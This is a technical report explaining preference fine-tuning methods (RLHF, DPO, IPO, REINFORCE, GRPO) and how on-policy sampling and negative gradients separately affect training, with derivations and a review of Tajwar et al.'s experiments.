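# Separating on-policy sampling from negative gradients in preference fine-tuning: the controlled experiments

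## Background: the training methods and the four combinations

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the responses that people, or automated judges standing in for them, prefer. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The best-known approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Many cheaper alternatives have appeared since 2023.

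Much of the argument about which method to use concerns two differences. Some methods generate new responses from the model throughout training, while others use a fixed dataset. Methods also differ in whether they actively lower the probability of bad responses or only raise the probability of good ones. Popular methods rarely differ in only one of these ways, so when one method beats another, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

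### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and in this role it is called a *policy*. Training starts from a model that has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy drifts from it.

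The data are comparisons. For each prompt a judge sees two responses, typically samples from the reference policy, and picks one. Call the preferred response $y_w$ (for "win") and the dispreferred one $y_l$ (for "lose"). Most methods assume that some hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ lies behind these choices, and link the two with the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

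Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance.

A *reward model* $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Developers fit it by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the fit unchanged. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and this will matter below. The learned score is also just a *proxy reward*. Experimenters who want to know whether training really helped often hold back a separate score, the *gold reward*, and treat it as the truth.

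With a reward in hand, the usual goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Without it, the policy will find responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

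This goal has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities multiplied up or down according to reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. In theory, then, the choice of method ought not to matter much, because the methods are all ways of approaching the same optimum. But as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out, arriving there would take full data coverage and infinite computation. With finite data and finite training, the loss and the source of the responses decide where the policy ends up.

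### The losses

The simplest method is supervised training on the preferred responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pref-FT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The model is trained to imitate the winner of each pair, and the loss does not use the loser. Tajwar and colleagues call this method Pref-FT. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call the same loss Best-of-2 because it trains on the better of two responses. Best-of-N extends this to $N$ responses by training the model to imitate the one with the highest reward.

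Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every response, but counts the better ones exponentially more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

With $\beta=1$, a response with reward 2 weighs about seven times as much as one with reward 0. The weights match the exponential factor in $\pi^*$, so if the responses come from the reference policy, RWR in effect imitates $\pi^*$. The weights are also always positive, so even a terrible response gets a small push towards higher probability.

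Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends on a single quantity, the margin by which the policy has come to favour the winner over the loser, compared with the reference policy:

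$$m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big].$$

In plain terms, DPO trains the policy to widen the gap between the two responses. A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

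The term after the minus sign inside the bracket pushes down the loser's probability. The factor in front of the bracket is large when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks once the winner is well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor. The loss does not require the winner's probability to rise. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, with the loser's falling further.

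Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same margin in a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

IPO trains the policy to reach a fixed margin over the reference policy and stop there, so *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) treats it as a regression towards that margin. If the margin overshoots the target, the update reverses and narrows it. DPO has no such correction, which is why Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit IPO's squared loss with keeping the policy close to the reference.

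REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, draws each response from the current policy and weights it by its reward, minus a baseline $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REINFORCE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the gradient treats both the sampled response and its weight as constants. The policy tries something, and the update makes it more or less likely depending on how it scored. A common baseline is the average reward in the batch. Below-average responses then carry a negative weight, and the update pushes them down. Without a baseline ($b=0$), everything depends on the sign of the raw reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers contribute nothing and the method is purely positive. If the reward comes from a learned model with its arbitrary zero point, then whether REINFORCE pushes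 anything down is more or less an accident.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, builds on this. It samples a batch of responses and takes several gradient steps on the batch instead of one. It also compares each response's current probability with its probability at sampling time, and once the two are too far apart, a clipping rule stops that response from moving the policy further. Most versions train a second network to predict the expected reward and use its prediction as a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

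### Two factors, four cells

*On-policy sampling* means training on responses drawn from the current policy or a very recent copy of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the source of the responses the main distinction in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*. They separate it from the older distinction between online and offline reinforcement learning, which depends on whether data collection continues during training. The two distinctions usually coincide, but a system that kept collecting responses from some other model throughout training would be online without being on-policy.

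Samples can also be more or less on-policy. PPO's second gradient step on a batch uses slightly *stale samples*, which come from a policy one step out of date. Pairs sampled from the reference policy are fully on-policy only for the first update and become less so with each later one.

A *negative gradient*, or push-down term, is a part of the update that gives some response's log-likelihood gradient a negative weight. This definition, from Tajwar and colleagues, covers only explicit pushes. Pref-FT also lowers the probability of some responses, because probabilities sum to one and raising any response's probability must lower others, but its update doesn't specify which ones.

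Crossing the two factors gives four cells:

| | With a push-down term | Without a push-down term |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh samples** | PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, online DPO and IPO | Online RWR, online Best-of-N, REINFORCE without a baseline when rewards are never negative |
| **Fixed data** | DPO, IPO | Pref-FT (Best-of-2), offline RWR, offline Best-of-N |

The placements follow Tajwar and colleagues, except for GRPO and REINFORCE without a baseline. Their classification does not list these two, so this report places them using the same definitions. DPO, IPO, RWR and Best-of-N appear twice because they are losses, which a researcher can apply to responses from either source. In online DPO, for instance, the current policy writes several responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

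Which combination a developer needs depends partly on money. Fresh sampling is expensive because the model has to generate text throughout training and something has to score it. A push-down term adds almost no expense but can destabilise training. When Tajwar and colleagues added one to Best-of-N, they had to switch it off for responses that were already improbable, because otherwise the loss could diverge to minus infinity.

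### Why whole methods make poor comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues compared three of these methods on summarising Reddit posts, starting each from the same model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did about 57% of the time, while supervised training on the preferred summaries barely improved on the starting model. The experiment was designed to test whether DPO worked, and it doesn't show that fresh samples are useless or that push-down terms are essential.

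Comparing PPO with DPO does not isolate the effect of sampling, even though both methods lower the probability of some responses. PPO also has a clipping rule, a different way of weighting responses and a separate reward model that makes its own errors, and in this experiment it used extra prompts that DPO never saw. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of fresh samples or create a false one. According to Lambert, later comparisons have tended to find the opposite, with DPO slightly behind. The comparison is also hard to fix while keeping PPO. Tang and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to run PPO on fixed data, since its design assumes samples from the policy, and they used IPO on both sides of their comparison instead.

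The contrast between DPO and supervised training has a different flaw. Both use fixed data and only DPO has a push-down term, but this is not their only difference. Only DPO's loss includes the reference policy and a factor that gives more weight to pairs the policy still gets wrong. The two losses also have different targets, since Pref-FT with unlimited data reproduces the distribution of winning responses, which is not $\pi^*$. Even if an experiment removed these other differences and found that pushing down helps on fixed data, it would leave open whether a push-down term still helps a policy that trains on its own fresh samples.

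A crossed, or *factorial*, design deals with this by filling all four cells and holding everything else as constant as possible. Suppose the four runs gave these win rates (invented, for illustration):

| | With push-down | Without push-down |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh samples** | 62% | 60% |
| **Fixed data** | 58% | 50% |

The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect over both settings of the other factor. Fresh sampling adds 4 points with a push-down term and 10 without, so its main effect is 7 points. The push-down term adds 2 points on fresh samples and 8 on fixed data, so its main effect is 5 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of sampling, $4 - 10 = -6$ points. A negative interaction means that the factors partly replace each other, so each adds less when the other is present. A positive interaction would mean that each adds more when the other is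 present.

Measuring the two separate effects and their interaction requires all four cells. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which is roughly what a comparison of PPO with supervised training does, would show a 12-point gain but not how much each factor contributed. Three cells would show the separate gains of 10 and 8 points, but not the interaction. Adding those gains to the 50% baseline would predict 68% for the combination, when the true figure is 62%.

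However, whether two effects interact depends on how they are measured. Effects that add up when measured by reward may look like partial substitutes when measured by win rate, because win rate cannot exceed 100% and gains shrink as it nears that limit.

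## What a push-down term does on fresh samples and on fixed data

An experimenter can switch fresh sampling and the push-down term on or off separately, but the term's effect depends on whether the samples are fresh. Adding it can leave the average update unchanged on fresh samples, whereas on fixed data it changes which responses gain probability and which lose it. A short piece of algebra explains this difference, which limits what any experiment on the two factors can show.

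### The zero-mean identity

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The policy's probabilities sum to one whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

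In other words, if an update raises the log-likelihood of every response exactly as often as the policy produces it, the pushes cancel. Now subtract a constant baseline $b$ from the reward in REINFORCE:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] - b\cdot 0.$$

The baseline determines whether REINFORCE has a push-down term, but it doesn't change the expected update, as Williams proved when introducing the method. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline need not be constant. It only has to be independent, given the prompt, of the response whose reward it offsets.

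A baseline does change the variance, meaning how widely the updates from finite batches scatter around their average. It usually reduces the scatter, which is why people use one, but *ABC* (2026) gives a counterexample. The policy chooses between an incorrect response with reward 0 and a correct one with reward 1, and the baseline is its exact average reward. If the policy gives the correct response with probability $p$, the variance of a one-sample update is $p(1-p)^3$ without the baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with it. The baseline therefore removes the variance at $p=0.5$ but makes it 64 times larger at $p=0.9$.

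A push-down term of this kind leaves the average direction of strictly on-policy REINFORCE updates unchanged, so it can improve training only through the noise in those updates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes a direct test on science questions, in which a constant baseline replaced GRPO's group average. The baseline was either 0, so that only correct answers counted, or 1, so that only wrong answers did. Training used 8 or 1,024 examples, always with fresh samples. Both variants reached about the same first-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, as the identity predicts. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for learning from wrong answers alone in mathematics, so the prediction does not hold in every training set-up.

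### An example with three responses

Suppose the policy produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B is correct, so it has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. In a simple model, each response has its own adjustable score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a response's log-likelihood with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for that response and 0 for the others, minus the vector of current probabilities. For B this is $(0,1,0)-(0.6,0.3,0.1)=(-0.6,\,0.7,\,-0.1)$.

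On fresh samples without a baseline, B turns up 30% of the time and the other two contribute nothing, so the expected update is $0.3\times(-0.6,\,0.7,\,-0.1)=(-0.18,\,0.21,\,-0.03)$. With a baseline of 0.3, the policy's average reward, B's weight drops to 0.7 and A and C each get a weight of $-0.3$. The three contributions are

$$(-0.126,\,0.147,\,-0.021)+(-0.072,\,0.054,\,0.018)+(0.018,\,0.009,\,-0.027),$$

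which again come to $(-0.18,\,0.21,\,-0.03)$.

Now train the same policy on a fixed dataset that contains the three responses in equal numbers:

| Training responses | Baseline | A (wrong, 0.6) | B (correct, 0.3) | C (wrong, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh** | any | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| **Fixed** | 0 | −0.20 | +0.233 | −0.033 |
| **Fixed** | 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.223 | −0.103 |
| **Fixed** | 1 | +0.067 | +0.20 | −0.267 |

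On fixed data, a baseline of 0.3 pushes C down three times as hard as no baseline does, but pushes A, the policy's most common wrong answer, down less. With a baseline of 1, the policy trains only on wrong answers, and A's logit rises.

If $\mu(y)$ is the share of response $y$ in the training data, a baseline adds $-b\,(\mu(y)-\pi_\theta(y))$ to the expected change in its logit. This pushes down responses that are more common in the data than in the policy's own output, and the effect vanishes when the two distributions match. On fixed data, the push on C continues because C remains a third of the dataset however rare it becomes under the policy. On fresh samples, the expected change in a response's logit is $\pi_\theta(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, so the pressure on C fades as the policy stops producing it. The average reward appears in that formula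 even when the method doesn't subtract it, so a method with only positive weights already lowers the logits of responses with below-average reward.

### The same cancellation for pairs

Contrastive losses behave similarly. Draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the current policy and let a judge label one the winner and the other the loser. Whatever the verdict, the winner and the loser are the same two responses, so

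$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big]=0.$$

The loser's expected gradient is therefore the exact opposite of the winner's. If every pair has the same weight,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big].$$

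Pushing down the loser doubles the expected update without changing its direction. Training only on the winners at twice the learning rate would give the same expected update.

This applies exactly to the first step of DPO when the pairs come from the reference policy. The policy and the reference are still identical then, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight $\beta/2$. The expected step is $\beta$ times the one that Pref-FT, plain supervised training on the winners, would take on the same pairs, and the two methods diverge only after it.

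Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a related result about SPIN, a method that pairs a demonstration from a fixed dataset, as the winner, with a fresh sample from the policy, as the loser. They analyse a version whose loss is linear in the margin, so every pair has the same weight. The push-down term then averages to zero, which they compare to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for every response, which should not change the policy. This version of SPIN therefore has the same expected gradient as ordinary supervised training on the demonstrations, which uses neither fresh samples nor a push-down term. The proof holds for any kind of model. The original SPIN's weights vary with the margin, so the equivalence does not carry over to it exactly.

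### When the cancellation fails

The factor of two holds only when every pair has equal weight. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, so from the second step on, the winners' and losers' gradients no longer offset each other exactly. Discarding pairs has a similar effect because it gives them zero weight. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs with one correct and one wrong response, and the policy answers a given prompt correctly with probability $p$. The push-down term then multiplies the update for that prompt by $1/(1-p)$, which is about 1.1 at $p=0.1$ and 10 at $p=0.9$. The direction of each prompt's update stays the same, but training as a whole shifts towards prompts that the policy already answers well.

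The expected update therefore depends on how an experimenter removes the negative gradient. In the three-response example, setting the baseline to zero does not change the expected update. Keeping the baseline of 0.3 and deleting the wrong responses gives $(-0.126,\,0.147,\,-0.021)$, which is 70% of the full update. At a prompt with a 90% success rate, deletion would leave only 10% of the full update. Deleting wrong samples from GRPO batches thus also changes how much weight each prompt gets.

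The group average that GRPO subtracts includes the response's own reward. This breaks the independence condition, but Han and Hu show that it only scales the gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, this gives more weight to prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. In small groups, the divisor varies with the response it rescales, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

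Stale samples break the identity because they come from a different distribution. In principle, developers can repair it by weighting each sample by an importance ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. But these ratios can become extreme, so practitioners usually clip them, and Han and Hu show that with clipped ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. For one such method, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how a negative baseline acts like a soft penalty on straying from the sampling policy, while a positive one makes the policy more deterministic. Some methods set the baseline below the average reward when they train on another policy's samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the intuition that failures the current policy did not produce are not particularly worth learning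 from.

Finally, the identity holds on average, but real training uses finite batches. If all eight sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE without a baseline gets no gradient from them, whereas a constant baseline of 0.3 pushes all eight down. These differences average out over many batches from the same policy, but each update changes the policy that generates the next batch, so two runs that start with the same expected gradient can end with different policies.

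### Where the probability goes

When an update lowers the probability of a response, the lost probability moves to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that most of it goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

Under a softmax, pushing down a response lowers its logit and raises every other response's logit in proportion to its own current probability. In the earlier three-response policy, a step of size 1 that only pushes down C, the rare wrong answer, changes the logits by $(+0.6,\,+0.3,\,-0.9)$ and moves the probabilities from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.71, 0.26, 0.03). C becomes rarer, but so does B, the correct answer, and A, the common wrong answer, gains from both. Pushing down A instead gives about (0.44, 0.44, 0.12), a clear improvement. Fresh samples contain A six times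 as often as C, so most of their push-down pressure falls on A, where it helps, but a fixed dataset may put much of the pressure on responses like C.

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single prediction, the pushed-down option loses probability and the most likely alternative gains it. They also describe a trend in which likely options gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, with a stronger effect when the distribution is already peaked or the pushed-down option was already improbable. Language models' distributions are usually peaked, and the rejected responses in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, so offline DPO tends to meet both conditions.

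To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-likelihood of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO. The exception was a sequence built from the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. Its log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, a larger rise than supervised training produced for the preferred responses, which went from −130 to −90.

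They also tested a remedy, which was to run supervised training on the losers as well as the winners before DPO, so that the losers would no longer be improbable when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This is decent evidence that the loser's starting probability matters, though the modified model had also seen twice as many responses in supervised training.

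The squeezing effect only partly explains DPO's behavior, because DPO raises the winner while lowering the loser. In the three-logit model, these two terms have equal weight, and their side effects on the other responses cancel exactly. A DPO step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the winner always gains probability. In a language model, the side effects cancel only partly, because once the two responses diverge, the model predicts each later token from different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the squeezing effect becomes more complicated when both terms act on whole sequences.

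In practice, the winner often loses probability, which is called *likelihood displacement*. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that DPO's loss permits this because it depends only on the margin between the two responses. Halving the probability of both leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any response outside the dataset. In their experiments, one DPO step on a single pair raised the winner's probability and lowered the loser's, but one step on many pairs at once lowered the probability of many winners. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one pair to affect others.

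The similarity between the two responses in a pair matters too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces displacement to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly, and shows that the freed probability can shift to responses that mean the opposite of the winner. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this. Tajwar and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. Both likelihoods fell when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, but the winner's rose when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where the two responses often came from models of different ability. Because both the model and the data changed, the comparison can't show that dissimilar pairs made the difference.

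Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a different explanation, based on how DPO's loss changes with the probabilities $\pi^+$ of the winner and $\pi^-$ of the loser:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

As the loser's probability approaches zero, the ratio grows without bound. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving winners and only suppresses losers, while probability disperses to unseen responses. But this growth depends largely on which quantity one differentiates by. Training adjusts parameters, and DPO gives the winner's and loser's log-likelihood gradients equal weight at every step. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues find that the gradients for individual token logits are on the same scale for both responses. The ratio is better read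 as a measure of how fast a small probability can shrink in relative terms than as evidence that the loser dominates the update.

Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is more useful. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, of which four served as winners, four as losers, and two never appeared in the data. The winners' probability rose at first, then fell, and the unseen responses gained probability. They then tried every combination of starting probabilities for winners and losers, using 0.12 to mimic responses from the model itself and 0.02 to mimic responses from elsewhere. With both at 0.12, the damage was mild, and the best response reached a probability of about 0.6. The pairs stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of the responses' starting probabilities, not of continual resampling. It also repeats the same few pairs for hundreds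 of epochs, whereas real DPO runs often make a single pass, and Yan and colleagues say the toy model exaggerates the effect.

Resampling adds a safeguard that a fixed dataset lacks. If probability shifts to a bad response outside the original data, that response will start to appear in the policy's samples. The next update can then push it back down, provided the reward model gives it a low score.

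### The mode-seeking explanation

Tajwar and colleagues propose that both factors help for the same reason, which is that they make training *mode-seeking*. Their explanation relies on the asymmetry of the KL divergence. The *forward* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ averages over the responses of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, and is large if the trained policy misses any of them. Minimising it is *mode-covering*, since it spreads probability over all the good responses. The *reverse* divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ averages over the trained policy's own responses, and is large if the policy produces responses that $\pi^*$ would not. Minimising it is mode-seeking, because the divergence can stay relatively small when the policy concentrates on a few good responses and gives the rest little probability.

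A flexible enough model would reach $\pi^*$ with either divergence, so Tajwar and colleagues compare how it gets there. For a model with a separate logit for each response, they prove that, under certain conditions, a single step on the reverse divergence moves probability more aggressively than a step on the forward one. Suppose two good responses have current probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, a bad one has 0.75, and the target is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). By their formulas, a forward step changes the logits in proportion to $(0.25,\,0.40,\,-0.65)$ and a reverse step in proportion to $(0.41,\,0.17,\,-0.58)$. The forward step gives the larger increase to the less probable good response, while the reverse step gives it to the more probable one.

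The connection to fresh sampling is sound for reinforcement learning. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the usual goal gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*),$$

so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse divergence. Tajwar and colleagues also prove that positive-only training on fixed data, such as offline RWR, minimises a forward divergence. The target there is the reference policy reweighted by the training weights.

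The paper's Lemma 6.1 extends the reverse-divergence result to positive-only training on fresh samples, but the proof assumes, without deriving it, that these methods optimize the reinforcement-learning objective. Online RWR's expected gradient is actually $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[e^{r(y)/\beta}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, which increases the average exponentiated reward and contains no penalty for drift from the reference policy. The looser conclusion still holds, because if every round of online RWR fitted its weighted samples perfectly, $k$ rounds would turn the reference policy into one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$, which concentrates on the highest-reward responses as $k$ grows.

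However, if positive-only training on fresh samples is already mode-seeking, then mode-seeking gives no reason to expect a further gain from adding a push-down term. This weakens mode-seeking as an explanation of both factors, because it would predict that the two are substitutes, whereas Tajwar and colleagues describe their benefits as complementary. Shenfeld and colleagues later separated the two factors directly in a 2025 four-way experiment on forgetting.

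The argument for push-down terms on fixed data is weaker still. Tajwar and colleagues do not claim that DPO or IPO minimises a reverse divergence. Their Lemma 6.2 instead compares the gap between the winner's and loser's log-likelihoods after updates with and without the push-down term, and shows that some dataset exists for which the term makes the gap at least as large. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. For a small step, a push-down term widens the gap whenever

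$$\|g_l\|^2 > g_w\cdot g_l.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the push-down term narrowed the gap for every possible loser, it would also do so on average over losers drawn from the current policy. But the right-hand side averages to zero over such losers by the zero-mean identity, while the left-hand side is positive. So the policy itself can produce at least one suitable loser. A developer can't infer from this whether the losers in a particular dataset, perhaps written by another model, are suitable.

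The gap can also widen while both likelihoods fall. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a push-down term helps the winner if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative on average, meaning that raising one response's likelihood does not also raise the other's. Pairs of responses that share much of their wording or meaning are likely to violate this condition, and likelihood displacement is worst for these pairs.

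## Tajwar et al. (2024): varying sampling and loss on toy problems and chat models

Tajwar and colleagues first varied how fresh the samples were, then compared losses with and without a push-down term on fixed data, and finally trained with contrastive losses on fresh samples. They used a toy problem, language models trained to write responses of a particular length, and chat models. Only the toy problem and the length tasks went through all three stages.

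### One training loop with two controls

Every method in the study uses the same training loop. Each round starts with a batch of $B$ responses, drawn from the current policy in online runs and from the preference dataset in offline runs. A reward model scores the responses if the method needs scores. The loop then splits the batch into minibatches of $M$ responses and makes $T$ passes over the batch, taking one gradient step per minibatch, for a total of $TB/M$ steps per round.

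Raising either $B$ or $T$ makes the samples staler. The length experiments that vary $B$ set it to 64, 128, 192 or 256, with a fixed minibatch size of 64 and one pass per batch. At $B=64$, the policy takes one step per round, on its own current responses. At $B=256$, it takes four steps per round, and the fourth uses responses sampled three updates earlier. Each response is used in only one gradient step, so after the same number of steps, all four runs have trained on the same number of responses.

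Raising $T$ makes the samples older within each round and also reduces the number of different responses the policy sees. With $B=64$ and $T=8$, the policy takes eight steps on the same 64 responses, so over the same number of steps it sees an eighth as many different responses as it would with $T=1$.

Three updates of staleness is very little compared with offline training, which uses the same responses for the whole run. The experiments on $B$ can therefore show whether slightly older samples do worse, but not how much worse a policy does if it never samples at all.

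### The test problems

The toy problem is a *bandit*, a task in which the learner makes a choice, receives a reward and starts again. Each prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100 and each response is ten tokens from the same vocabulary, so there are $10^{20}$ possible responses. The reward is the average, over the ten tokens, of a score that depends on the token's number $a$. There are two versions:

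$$R_1(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\Big),\qquad R_2(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\Big).$$

The starting policy's token probabilities peak near token 15. It therefore already produces the best tokens under $R_2$ often, while token 70, the best under $R_1$, is only about a ninth as likely as token 15. Because the reward averages over tokens, a policy can improve gradually towards either peak without first finding a complete good response. The policy is a transformer with 0.9 million parameters. It trains on the exact reward, so errors in a learned reward model do not affect the results. Tajwar and colleagues ran each bandit experiment with five random seeds and picked the best of ten learning rates.

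The length tasks use language models, and the true reward depends only on how long the response is. The policy doesn't see this reward. It trains against a reward model learned from preference pairs, and the true length serves as the gold reward. There are three tasks:

- In **Min Length**, shorter responses are better, so the ideal response is empty.
- In **Mode Length**, the best responses are those closest to the dataset's average length of 203.
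- **Skew Length** also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data are cut to a random length, usually a short one. The other 5% are ordinary samples from the starting model.

Comparing Min Length with Mode Length shows the effect of moving the reward's peak away from what the starting policy usually writes. Comparing Min Length with Skew Length shows the effect of *coverage*, meaning how well the preference data overlap with the starting policy's own responses. No task had both a nearby peak and poor coverage, so the study can't show whether coverage matters when the peak is nearby.

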